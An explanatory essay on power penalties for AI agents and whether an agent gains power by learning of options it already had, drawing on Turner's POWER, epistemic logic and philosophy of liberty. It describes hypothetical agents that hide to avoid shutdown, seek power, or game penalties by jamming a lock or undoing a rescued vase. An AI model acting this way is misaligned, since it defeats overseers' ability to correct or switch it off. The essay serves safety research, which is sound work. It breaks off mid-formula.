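# Whether an AI agent gains power by learning about options it already had

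## Penalties on power and the problem of discovered options

A power penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent has, or gains, the ability to bring about many different outcomes. AI safety researchers have proposed such penalties as a safeguard for agents whose goals may turn out to be wrong. An agent can become able to do more because the world changes, for instance when somebody hands it a tool, or because it learns of something it could have done all along. A penalty that ignored the new tool would have little point. Whether a penalty counts the new knowledge, and whether it should, depends on how one defines power and on whose knowledge goes into the calculation.

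### Agents, values and world models

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that most of this work comes from, an agent acts in an environment over many time steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the environment's state, and picks an action, which influences the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines as a mapping from the agent's task and history (everything it has observed and done so far) to probabilities over actions. History can matter even to an agent that sees the whole physical scene, because past events help it work out how the environment behaves. Two agents in identical rooms may therefore differ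 in what they can get done, because one of them has seen something useful before.

An agent receives reward at each step, and the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes an effective agent as one that chooses by value instead of by immediate reward alone. The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ to the power k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward received now. With γ at 0.99, it counts for about nine tenths as much.

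The optimal value of a state, as *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) defines it, is the most that any policy could obtain from there. The Q-value of an action is the value of taking that one action now and then acting as well as possible:

Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × (expected optimal value of the next state)

The optimal value of a state is then the Q-value of the best action in it. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) compute this quantity, which they call attainable utility, for many reward functions, including ones the agent is not trying to maximize. For example, a robot that paints cars also has an attainable utility for stacking pallets. The online post *Towards a New Impact Measure* illustrates the idea by distinguishing the dollars a person has from the additional dollars they could get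 within a year if they acted optimally.

Calculating any of this requires knowing what each action leads to. An agent's world model is its own estimate of that, and it can be wrong or have gaps. (Zhu uses the term more broadly, for learned representations of an environment that help with understanding it or deciding what to do in it.)

### Why penalize power, and by whose model

The case for penalizing power starts from the difficulty of writing down the right reward function. Designers who get it wrong will want to correct it, but an agent that has gathered resources or made itself hard to switch off can stop them. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues for instrumental convergence, the thesis that gaining power and resources serves most objectives, so a mistaken objective would usually push an agent to seek them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points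 to an early sign of this in a game of hide-and-seek, where agents scored only for hiding or finding each other learned to lock movable blocks in place and use ramps. A penalty would give an agent less reason to gather power, and designers could apply it without knowing the right goal. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water in among delicate electronic equipment. They would rather the robot did not bring the water there, even if it has no plan to spill or use any. However, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usefulness of power for many goals does not show that agents would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. If that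 is right, a power penalty guards against a smaller danger than its proponents suppose, but it is still unclear how the penalty treats learning.

Any such penalty needs a model, meaning somebody's estimate of what actions lead to, because it has to put a number on what the agent could do after an action, usually before the agent takes it. Most of the agents in the small grid-shaped test worlds of *Conservative Agency* planned with perfect models. Nobody has a perfect model outside a test world, and the natural substitute is the model the agent already plans with, which *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses. An agent may have a model even if its designers gave it no explicit one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which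 its policy encodes. However, the proof gives no guarantee about goals at which the agent does badly, including those it has not yet discovered how to achieve.

### The cabinet and the keypad

Suppose a cabinet has a keypad lock with a four-digit code, and a single wrong entry locks it permanently. An agent that does not know the code has one guess, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If wrong entries had no penalty, the agent could try the codes one by one and would eventually open the cabinet, after about 5,000 attempts on average.

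Suppose the agent's arm can reach the cabinet's keypad, but the agent does not know the code. Opening the cabinet is already an option, meaning something the agent could bring about by some sequence of actions open to it, because it can press the right keys. The option is latent because the agent does not know how to use it. The agent then works out the code from records it already holds, and can now open the cabinet. This is a discovery, which is a change in what the agent knows that makes a latent option usable while the world outside the agent stays the same.

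Suppose instead that the agent knows the code but has no arm that reaches the keypad, so no sequence of its actions opens the cabinet. A technician then fits an arm, and the agent can open it. This is an acquisition, a change in the world that gives the agent an option it did not have.

Both stories end with an agent that has an arm and a code. A measure of power based only on the agent's final state must give both the same score, so any measured difference between discovery and acquisition must come from the starting points.

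Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 at the moment the cabinet opens and 0 otherwise, entering a whole code counts as one action, and γ is 0.9. For somebody who knows the code, entering it has a Q-value of 1, entering any other code has a Q-value of 0, and waiting one step has a Q-value of 0.9, since the agent could still open the cabinet a step later. The attainable utility is the highest of these, which is 1. For an agent that considers all 10,000 codes equally likely, every entry has a Q-value of 0.0001, so the attainable utility is also 0.0001. When that agent learns the code, the attainable utility under its own model rises from 0.0001 to 1, but under the better-informed model it was 1 all along. In the arm example, the attainable utility is 0 before the technician's visit and 1 after it under both models, provided that neither foresaw the visit.

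Amodei and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent locked in a small room has more influence over the world once it has a key. They measure influence by empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's actions can carry into later events. Getting a key is an acquisition, but a code that opens the same door is only information. Real cases can involve both acquisition and discovery. In the hide-and-seek game, the ramps were part of the environment before any seeker had learned to use one, so learning to use them was a discovery, while locking a block in place changed the world.

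### Three readings of the question

If an agent learns something that makes a latent option usable, and the world outside the agent stays the same, has the agent gained power that should be penalized? Rob Miles asked Turner a similar question after Turner gave a short talk on power under the online name TurnTrout. If an agent in a box can think of a good plan for getting out, Miles asked, isn't there a sense in which it already has that power?

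Whether discovery raises power depends partly on how power is defined. In the cabinet example, discovery doesn't raise power if power means what a fully informed agent could attain, but it does if power means what this agent could attain by its own estimate. Turner's talk describes power as the ability to achieve goals in general, and in ordinary speech "ability" can mean either.

One can calculate whether a given penalty applies to the discovery, and the answer need not follow the definition of power. Suppose the penalty compares acting with doing nothing, and a technician is about to read the code aloud where the agent can hear it. The agent will learn the code whether or not it acts, so it incurs no penalty, even though its own estimate of what it can attain rises 10,000-fold. If the agent has to open a file to see the code, opening the file causes that rise, and the same formula may penalize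 it.

Whether a discovery increases an agent's power is a separate question from whether designers should penalize it. One designer might agree that the agent's power went up but still not want to penalize the discovery, because an assistant penalized for everything it learns will be a poor assistant. An agent that designs solar cells, for example, has to read some materials science. Another designer might hold that the agent gained no power, strictly speaking, but want to penalize the discovery anyway, because the contents of the cabinet were safe only as long as the agent was ignorant. "It could have done that all along" is a claim about the definition of power, and it doesn't show that a particular formula leaves the discovery unpenalized or that the formula should do so.

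### Level and change

A penalty can apply to how much power an agent has or to how much its power changes. Amodei and colleagues considered the first kind, which penalizes an agent for whatever influence it has at the time. They also saw that it creates a perverse incentive, because an agent penalized for being able to break a vase can avoid the penalty by destroying the vase. The same incentive arises with the cabinet if an agent that knows the code is penalized at every step for being able to open the door. The agent may be unable to forget the code, but it can end the penalties by typing a wrong one, which removes its option to open the door.

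A penalty on change gives a very different total from a penalty on the level. Suppose the agent discovers the code at the start of step four in a ten-step run and leaves the cabinet shut. Suppose also that the penalty uses the agent's own estimate of its attainable utility for opening the cabinet, leaving out the 0.0001. A penalty on the level is 1 at every step from the fourth to the tenth, for a total of 7. A penalty on change is 1 at step four and 0 at every other step, for a total of 1. If the agent had known the code from the beginning, the totals would be 10 for the level and 0 for change. A penalty on change therefore depends on when the agent learned the code, because it excludes whatever the agent knew at the start.

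A penalty on change also needs a baseline to measure the change from, and Turner and colleagues consider several. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may be penalized for things that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it is the state that would have come about had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might save it, collect the reward and then dispose of it to match the baseline. Turner and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that same step. The choice of baseline affects how long a discovery counts. If the agent learns a code on Monday, the code still counts on Friday when the baseline is the starting state, so the penalty works much like a penalty on the agent's level of power, with an allowance for the power it had at first. When the baseline is doing nothing at the current step,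 the code no longer counts by Friday, because the agent would be able to use it anyway.

A penalty on change may count losses of ability, gains, or both. Losses matter because the goal that the agent can no longer serve might be the correct one. Turner and colleagues also count gains, which they concede looks confusing at first, since nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. They count gains because of cases where doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off. In such a case, hiding in the factory raises what the agent can attain compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. Counting both also removes the reward for sabotaging the cabinet, because typing a wrong code is now penalized as a loss. But a discovery appears in the agent's own estimates as a gain, which a penalty on losses alone would never cover. A penalty that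 also counts gains, so that it covers avoiding shutdown, may therefore penalize the agent for learning the code too.

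## Having an option and knowing how to use it

Before the agent at the cabinet learned the code, it could already press the right keys, but it did not know which keys were right. The claim that it "could open the cabinet" is therefore ambiguous. Logicians and philosophers have studied this ambiguity for decades, often using safes and locks as examples, and their distinctions help state exactly what a discovery changes.

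### Three conditions on the keypad

Let c stand for a four-digit code that the agent is able to key in, and let Opens(c) mean that keying in c would open the cabinet. The symbol ∃c means "there is a code c such that", and K means "the agent knows that". Somebody who claims that the agent can open the cabinet might mean any of these:

The agent has the option: ∃c Opens(c)

The agent knows that it has the option: K ∃c Opens(c)

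The agent knows how to use the option: ∃c K Opens(c)

The two formulas with a K differ only in the order of their symbols. An agent that has read the lock's manual knows that one of the 10,000 codes works, so K ∃c Opens(c) is true. ∃c K Opens(c) is true only if there is a particular code, such as 7351, that the agent knows is right. Philosophers call the knowledge that some code works *de dicto* (about what is said), and the knowledge that 7351 works *de re* (about the thing). Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, illustrates the difference with a sentence adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine, "Ralph knows that someone is a spy." Most people know that there are spies, but few could identify one.

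An agent that knows how to open the cabinet also knows that it can, and an agent that knows it can is right about that, since nobody can know something false. The implications don't run the other way, as four agents show:

| Agent | Has the option | Knows that it has it | Knows how to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the code but has no arm | no | no | no |
| Has an arm but thinks the keypad works the lights | yes | no | no |
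| Has an arm and has read the manual | yes | yes | no |
| Has an arm and knows the code | yes | yes | yes |

In a discovery, the agent could already open the lock by entering some code (∃c Opens(c)), and it learns which code that is (∃c K Opens(c)). In an acquisition, the agent becomes able to open the lock by entering some code, but it may still not know which one. For example, if a technician fits an arm to an agent that doesn't know the code, the agent gains a latent option, meaning one it has but doesn't know how to use.

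An agent can also learn that it has an option without learning how to use it, as when it finds out that the keypad works a lock and not the lights. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) gives a wartime example in which the British, after an intelligence report about the Germans, know that they have some way to save a convoy but don't know what it is.

### Knowing which action to take

In *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (1985), reprinted in his technical report, Moore objects that most AI planning systems assumed complete knowledge of the situation. They treated an agent as able to reach a goal if it could physically perform some action that would achieve it. By that standard, anyone who can turn a safe's dial can open the safe, even without knowing the combination.

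To fix this, Moore requires the agent to know what action to take. "Dial the combination" correctly describes how to open the safe, and every agent that understands locks knows this, but an agent that doesn't know the combination cannot follow the description. Moore therefore asks for a description that picks out the same action in every situation the agent considers possible, as "dial 7351" does. He compares such a description to a computer program, which a machine can run as written.

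He makes the idea precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. Before the discovery, 10,000 worlds are compatible with what the agent knows, each with a different working code. The agent knows that it can open the cabinet because every world has a working code, but it doesn't know how because no single code works in all of them.

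Suppose the agent learns the digits of 7351 one at a time. The number of open worlds falls from 10,000 to 1,000, then to 100, 10 and 1, and the agent meets the logical condition for knowing how to open the cabinet only after the last digit. If it is allowed a single guess, it estimates its attainable utility for opening the cabinet at 0.0001 before learning any digits, and the estimate rises to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 as it learns them. A power penalty that uses attainable utility can therefore respond to partial discoveries.

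Some early logics of ability left out this requirement. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber in a bank vault who needs a code to open the safe. If he types a wrong code, the vault door will shut and trap him. One logic, built by adding a formalism for knowledge to an existing formalism for what agents can bring about, implied that the robber could open the safe, and even that he knew he could. It allowed strategies such as "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on. The robber can't follow this rule, because the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is.

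It isn't enough to accept only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations the agent can't tell apart. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. "Type 23087 regardless" is a uniform strategy that works, but the robber knows only that some uniform strategy works, not which one. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore require a single strategy that succeeds in every situation the agent can't distinguish from the real one. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, use the same test for know-how, and have separate operators for having a strategy, knowing that one has it, and knowing how to achieve the goal. Their example is a traveler at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death.

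Researchers need different readings of "ability" for different purposes. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) uses a reading in which ability depends on knowledge, because analyzing security protocols requires it. A password protects an account only from people who don't know it. If ability meant only that some sequence of keystrokes would work, anyone with a keyboard would count as able to log in to every password-protected account.

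The knowledge-dependent reading also takes more computation. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) distinguishes being able to identify and carry out a strategy from what an agent might bring about through lucky guesses. A computer can check what lucky guesses could achieve in time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Checking whether the agent can identify a strategy is at least as hard as the traveling salesman problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. A penalty that exactly tracked what an agent knows how to do could therefore take far longer to calculate than one that tracked only the options it has.

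Discoveries that an agent makes by thinking raise a further difficulty. Moore assumes, as a simplification, that agents know everything that follows logically from what they know. In the original cabinet story, the agent worked out the code from records it already held. If those records imply the code, then under Moore's assumption the agent knew how to open the cabinet all along and discovered nothing. The same is true of Miles's agent in a box, which thinks up a way out.

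Moore compares the assumption to ignoring friction in physics, and he would withdraw it in a particular case given evidence against it. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) allows for agents that don't satisfy the assumption, so an agent may be able to carry out a suitable plan without realizing that it has one. A penalty meant to cover discoveries needs a less idealized account like this, in which an agent counts as ignorant of a conclusion until it has drawn it.

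### Affordances in the world and in the agent's estimate

Psychologists, designers and roboticists often call an option an affordance, but they disagree about whether the word covers options the agent doesn't know about. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term for the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular animal. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, illustrate his idea with water, which affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. In this example, the affordance depends on the environment and the animal's body, but not on what the animal knows.

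Khetarpal and colleagues turn this into a definition for reinforcement learning. They give each action a an intent, which is the distribution of next states that the action is supposed to produce. The action is an affordance in state s, to within a tolerance ε, if

d(intended next states, actual next states) ≤ ε

where d is a distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 to 1. In a grid world, for example, moving left is an affordance everywhere except in squares with a wall immediately to the left. If the intent is an open cabinet, then keying in 7351 is an affordance even with ε at 0, and every other code fails unless ε is 1. The agent's knowledge appears nowhere in the calculation, so learning the code adds no affordance, but fitting the arm does.

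Baldassarre, Lord and colleagues (2019), in *An Embodied Agent Learning Affordances With Intrinsic Motivations and Solving Extrinsic Tasks*, instead define an affordance as the agent's own estimate of the probability that an action on an object will achieve its goal. Their simulated agent first explores a set of colored shapes without an assigned task and learns which actions succeed on which shapes. It then uses these estimates to rearrange the shapes on request. Its affordances change as it learns, even where the shapes stay the same. On the keypad, every code starts with an affordance of 0.0001. Discovering the correct code raises the affordance of 7351 to 1 and lowers that of each of the other 9,999 codes to 0, so a discovery can destroy affordances as well as create them.

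In practice, the two definitions are more similar than they seem. Khetarpal and colleagues also propose that agents learn affordances from data and treat actions outside the learned set as impossible, which makes planning faster. An agent that had wrongly left 7351 out of that set would plan as though it could not open the cabinet.

In design, Donald Norman distinguishes real affordances from perceived ones. William Gaver calls an affordance hidden if nothing perceptible points to it, and false if appearances suggest an affordance that isn't there. The right code on an unmarked keypad is a hidden affordance.

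### Whether ignorance takes away power

Political philosophers have argued about whether ignorance makes a person less free. Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, imagines being trapped in a cell whose door has a combination lock. Nothing stops the prisoner from punching in any series of digits, including the correct one, 7-3-5-1-9-2-8. Garnett nevertheless thinks that the prisoner is not at liberty to open the lock. His reasoning, which applies to ability as well as liberty, runs as follows:

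1. A person is able to do something only if they would succeed if they tried.
2. A prisoner who doesn't know the combination would fail if they tried to open the lock.
3. So the prisoner isn't able to open the lock, although they are able to punch in the digits that would open it.

Garnett's main opponent is the political philosopher Ian Carter, who holds that redescribing an action doesn't create a new freedom. Applied to the cell, Carter's view gives this argument:

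1. Punching in 7-3-5-1-9-2-8 and opening the lock are the same action under two descriptions.
2. Whether a person is free to perform an action doesn't depend on how one describes it.
3. The prisoner is free to punch in 7-3-5-1-9-2-8.
4. So the prisoner is free to open the lock.

Garnett finds the conclusion absurd, since it means that the captors have failed to imprison anybody, and he blames the claim that descriptions make no difference. He gives the example of a soccer player who has an open goal in the last minute while the team is losing 4–0. The player is free to score but not to win the match, so these must be different freedoms, even though in another match a single kick might do both. Carter can reply that scoring at 4–0 down would not be winning, whereas punching in the right digits would be opening the lock. The soccer case shows that someone can sometimes do one kind of action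 without doing the other, but not that one action on one occasion involves two freedoms, so Garnett's argument depends mostly on the prisoner example.

Carter belongs to a tradition that counts an obstacle as a limit on freedom only if other people are responsible for it. Garnett notes that most recent writers in this tradition, including Carter, accept that ignorance can limit freedom if someone else is responsible for it. On this view, an agent whose designers hid the code would be less free than one whose designers never thought to mention it. The distinction may be sensible for political complaints, but it matters little for a power penalty, because the contents of the cabinet are equally safe from both agents.

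A person can also agree with Carter about freedom and still think that ignorance reduces power. Thomas Hobbes, as Garnett reads him, treated limits inside a person as limits on power, not on liberty. On that view, the prisoner is free to leave but lacks the power to do so until he learns the combination. Carter's argument therefore gives less support than it first seems to for the claim that an agent gains no power when it discovers the code.

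Garnett also has an argument about measurement. One action has endlessly many true descriptions. For example, scoring a goal might also be described as kicking the ball at the moment an asteroid hit Alpha Centauri. If every description counted as a separate freedom, everybody would have infinitely many, and nobody could compare amounts of freedom. Garnett avoids this by leaving out whatever a person doesn't know how to do, such as timing a kick to match a collision they don't know about. Designers who want to measure an agent's power face a similar problem, but they can solve it without mentioning knowledge, by fixing a finite list of states and goals in advance. The small grid worlds used for testing impact penalties have such lists built in.

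### Hard cases

If the agent learns the code and then forgets it, the option still exists, and the agent may remember that it does, but the agent no longer knows how to use it, so the option is latent again. Naumov and Tao show that future forgetting can also make a plan unworkable from the start. In their example, an agent chooses which of two identical-looking forks to go to, and when it chooses, it could work out which road it will need. If it forgets its choice before it arrives, it doesn't know which road to take. Similarly, an agent that reads the code in the morning and loses its memory at noon can't use the code in the evening. A penalty on gains in know-how would apply again each time such an agent reread the code, although the lock had not changed.

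An agent that can look up the code in a second seems to know how to open the cabinet already. Moore agrees. Under the second half of his definition of "can", an agent can achieve a goal if it knows what to do first and knows that it will be able to achieve the goal after doing it. So somebody holding a piece of paper with the combination on it can open the safe, because they can read the combination and then dial it. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) proves a general principle of this kind for strategies with many steps: a group that knows how to reach a position where it will know how to achieve a goal already knows how to achieve it. The missing knowledge may also come from other people. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to work out a plan for its own staff to carry out.

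The size of a discovery therefore depends on what the agent already knew about its sources. If γ is 0.9 and the agent knows it can read the code from the paper in one step, its attainable utility for opening the cabinet is 0.9 before it reads and 1 afterwards. If the search would take 20 steps, its attainable utility beforehand is about 0.12. If the agent doesn't know that the paper has anything to do with the cabinet, its attainable utility is 0.0001, even while it is holding the paper.

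An agent might also open the cabinet by accident, for instance by pressing 7351 while wiping the keypad with a cloth. It would then have used the option without ever knowing how to. A trained AI model might likewise use an option without having anything we would call knowledge of it. Keeping an agent ignorant therefore makes some outcomes unlikely without ruling them out, and how unlikely depends on the lock. If wrong entries carried no penalty, the agent would know how to open the cabinet without knowing the code, because it would know that trying every code would succeed. However, an agent can know how to do something and still have little attainable utility for doing it. Here, the attainable utility would be only about 0.001 with γ at 0.9, since success would usually come thousands of steps later, and about 0.1 with γ at 0.999.

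Finally, suppose the agent is certain that the code is 1234, but trying this code locks the cabinet for good. The agent estimates its attainable utility as 1, and 1234 counts as a perfect affordance under Baldassarre and colleagues' definition. Yet the agent doesn't know how to open the cabinet, and it doesn't know that it lacks this know-how. Naumov and Tao's logic rules out such an agent, because one of its axioms is that whoever lacks know-how knows that they lack it. Moore rejects the corresponding principle for knowledge in general because people can have false beliefs. Agents with imperfect world models will sometimes be in this position. A penalty based on the agent's own estimate would then apply to an ability it doesn't have, and if the agent learned that 1234 was wrong, its estimated power would fall from 1 to about 0.0001.

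The opposite error is also possible. An agent might misread a note about a different cabinet and become convinced, correctly but by coincidence, that the code is 7351. Most philosophers would deny that it knows the code, but it would open the cabinet on the first try. A designer who cares about the contents needs to know whether the agent would succeed if it tried, which is Garnett's test. Policy-relative POWER, which scores the plans an agent would come up with, is closer to that test than the agent's confidence or knowledge is.

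## The power of an ideal agent and of the actual one

The original definition of POWER does not depend on what the agent knows or which plans it would come up with. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to find out whether agents with very different goals would tend to keep their options open, so they could assume an agent that always acts as well as possible. That assumption works less well for measuring what a particular agent can do. In an appendix, they define a second version without it, and only that version can change when an agent discovers an option it already had.

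### Averaging over goals

Turner and colleagues start from V*(s), the optimal value of the agent's current state s, and average it over many reward functions R, each of which stands for a possible goal and here depends only on the state. They then correct this average in two ways. They subtract R(s), because the agent receives it merely for being where it is. They also rescale the result, because a sum of rewards over a long future tends to grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. This gives

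POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

The arithmetic is simplest if each state's reward is an independent random draw, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and γ is so close to 1 that only the state where the agent settles matters. An agent that can settle in any of n states will pick the one with the highest reward. Its POWER is the average of the highest of n draws, which is n/(n + 1). A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, a choice of two final states gives 2/3, and three gives 3/4.

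Suppose the cabinet can end up permanently shut, open or jammed by a wrong code. An agent with an arm can leave the cabinet alone, enter 7351 or enter another code, so its POWER is 3/4. An agent without an arm can only leave the cabinet shut, so its POWER is 1/2. The technician's visit therefore raises POWER from 1/2 to 3/4, even if the agent doesn't know the code. When the agent later learns the code, POWER stays at 3/4.

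No discovery can change POWER, because V* is the value of the best of all policies. "Enter 7351" is one of those policies, whether or not the agent has any reason to choose it. The formula also depends on the current state, the discount factor, the range of goals and the real effects of actions, and a discovery changes none of these.

A designer who doesn't know the code can still calculate POWER. Some policy opens the cabinet whatever the code is, so POWER is 3/4 for each of the 10,000 possible codes and also on average. This calculation finds the best policy for each code and then averages over the codes. The agent's estimate of its attainable utility for opening the cabinet was 0.0001 because it is calculated in the opposite order, averaging over the codes before picking the best entry, and only in that order does not knowing the code lower the result.

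POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest possible POWER. A listener called habryka raised the same problem after Turner's talk, which he gave under the name TurnTrout. Turner replied that in an environment with finitely many states, one can draw every state's reward the same way, without knowing which goals are reasonable.

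### The lottery ticket and the soldiers

Turner and colleagues give an example in which POWER conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "power". There is a policy under which you choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery with high probability.

The example works best for a scratch card, because the winning card already exists when you choose, and the best policy picks it almost every time. If a machine will draw the numbers at random next Saturday, even the best policy almost never wins. The two buyers may have the same chance of winning as far as either can tell, but POWER differs between them because it accounts for the randomness of the draw and not for a buyer's ignorance of which card wins.

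In the talk, Turner gave a more dramatic example, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Turner argued that your average optimal value is probably still high, because human brains are not secure systems and some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate everybody watching. Most optimal policies would begin with those twitches and then pursue whatever the goal was. One reader of the transcript responded to this claim with "What?", and another defended it by pointing to epilepsy. A third found it plausible but wasn't sure it was probable. The scratch card example illustrates the same point without speculation about brains.

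Turner wanted a measure on which the person facing the soldiers has little power, because the policies that would save that person are not "cognitively accessible". Turner proposed measuring how well this particular person, or this particular algorithm, could achieve many goals. In a later interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety hosted by Daniel Filan, Turner called optimal policies "pretty unrealistic in real world settings" and applied the same idea to AI, arguing that an agent will not seek outcomes in which it has a lot of power if it doesn't know how to bring them about.

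One could defend POWER as an upper limit on the power an agent can reach by learning. A designer who keeps POWER low then need not worry about what the agent might discover. But the limit may be high in nearly every situation. If the right twitches would disarm a firing squad, then a person facing one has almost as much POWER as a person who is free, and a designer could hardly use the measure to tell a dangerous situation from a safe one.

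### Scoring the agent's own plans

To measure what an imperfect agent can do, Turner and colleagues introduce a function called pol. It takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy, which they describe informally as the best one the agent knows about. Policy-relative POWER uses this policy in place of the optimal one:

Policy-relative POWER(s) = average over R of [(1 − γ) × value of following pol(R, γ) from the next state on]

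If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

They illustrate the difference with an environment in which the agent has 10^(10^10) actions at every step, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In the starting state, half of the actions lead to a left state and the other half to a right state. From the left state, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. From the right state, one action leads to outcome 3, another leads to outcome 4, and all the rest lead to outcome 5.

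The agent begins by trying random actions in a simulator. It soon learns how to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but has practically no chance of finding the two special actions on the right. Even a trillion tries a second since the beginning of the universe would total fewer than 10^30.

Turner and colleagues distinguish three stages of knowledge. At first the agent knows nothing about the environment, so it acts at random whatever its goal is, and it receives an average reward of 1/2. At the second stage it can reach the best of outcomes 1, 2 and 5, which gives 3/4. At the third it can reach the best of all five, which gives 5/6. The same method gives scores for the left and right states:

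| What the agent knows | Starting state | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five outcomes | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The last row is also the ordinary POWER of each state, which is the same at all three stages. At the second stage, going right therefore still leads to more ordinary POWER, because three outcomes are possible there. But going left leads to more policy-relative POWER, because the agent knows how to reach two outcomes there and only one on the right.

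This disagreement changes where a penalty would push the agent at the second stage. A penalty on ordinary POWER would push it to the left, but a penalty on policy-relative POWER would push it to the right, where it can do little for now but has the most left to discover. If it then found the two special actions, its score would rise from 1/2 to 3/4. It will never find them among 10^(10^10) actions, but a four-digit code is much easier to find.

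Turner and colleagues conclude that a limited agent can gain power by improving pol or by moving to states where its current pol can achieve more. Discoveries, including those the agent makes by thinking, count as improving pol. To reach the third stage, the agent has to know what every action does and be able to work out the best plan from that knowledge.

How much a discovery adds depends on what the agent could already do. When rewards are uniform, discovering how to reach a third final state raises an agent's score by 1/12, but discovering how to reach a hundredth raises it by only about 0.0001. A penalty on gains in policy-relative POWER would therefore fall mainly on agents that can do very little, unless the designer chose a different range of goals or rescaled the measure.

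Policy-relative POWER can also go down when an agent becomes convinced of something false. Applied to the cabinet, the two measures come out as follows:

| Agent | POWER | Policy-relative POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Has no arm | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Has an arm but no idea of the code | 3/4 | about 2/3 |
| Has an arm and is sure that the code is 1234 | 3/4 | about 5/8 |
| Has an arm and knows that the code is 7351 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

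The agent with no idea of the code can choose between leaving the cabinet shut and jamming it, which gives an average reward of about 2/3. The agent that is sure the code is 1234 does worse. For a third of goals, an open cabinet is the best outcome, so the agent enters 1234 and jams the lock, which gives an average reward of 3/8. For the other two thirds, it gets the best outcome, with an average reward of 3/4, so its overall average is 5/8. The agent itself would estimate 3/4. Calculating the 5/8 requires combining the agent's plans with the real effects of its actions, so only somebody who knows more about the cabinet than the agent does can do it.

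### Which plans could the agent find?

Using policy-relative POWER also requires specifying pol. After Turner's talk, Ben Pace said he had no good sense of how to define which solutions a human could find. He found it just as unclear for AI systems, which might at some point become able to take much more control of the world, and he didn't know how to tell when they could.

Turner suggested imagining an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, by some general measure, and giving it many different reward functions. One could limit what it can find by capping how much history it learns from or how long it searches. Turner added that these were not yet clean answers.

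The two limits affect different kinds of discovery. If pol uses only what the agent has observed so far, reading the code on a piece of paper can change pol. The limit on search time matters for discoveries the agent makes by thinking. Suppose the agent's records imply the code, but working it out takes an hour. If the designer lets pol search for ten minutes, the agent's plans don't include opening the cabinet until it has worked out the code, and the discovery raises its score from about 2/3 to 3/4. If the designer allows two hours, the score is 3/4 from the start and the discovery adds nothing. The time limit also determines whether Miles's agent in a box could already leave before it thought of a plan. The definition of policy-relative POWER doesn't specify which limit to choose.

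Filan asked about a different assumption. Pol takes a goal as an input, but many trained agents have no such input. An agent that has learned to play an Atari game may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, but nobody knows how to replace that goal with another and see what the agent would do. Turner agreed that this would be a real worry for anyone implementing the measure, but defended the division into algorithm and goal as a conceptual tool. That defense is reasonable for someone trying to understand what people mean by power, but designers of a power penalty have to implement the measure. They would have an easier time with an agent whose policy takes its task as an input, as in Zhu's definition, because they could give it other tasks and watch how it did, though only tasks they thought of.

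A reader of the transcript pointed out a further complication if an agent uses its own future behavior to calculate its penalty. The reader imagined an agent about to step towards a button that would make it omnipotent. If the agent expects one step to lead to more, it will assign the first step a large penalty. But if that step is also on the way to its ordinary task, the agent might expect the penalty to stop it from going further, and so assign the step only a small penalty. To avoid this, pol would have to return what the agent would do for each goal if no penalty restrained it.

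### A model of limited human planners

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, work out a detailed counterpart of pol for people. They want an AI system, which they call the robot, to increase human power, so it needs an estimate of what people can achieve given their limitations. They take a goal to be a set of states that a person might want to reach, and they define the person's power in bits as

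log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of (probability of reaching the goal)^ζ

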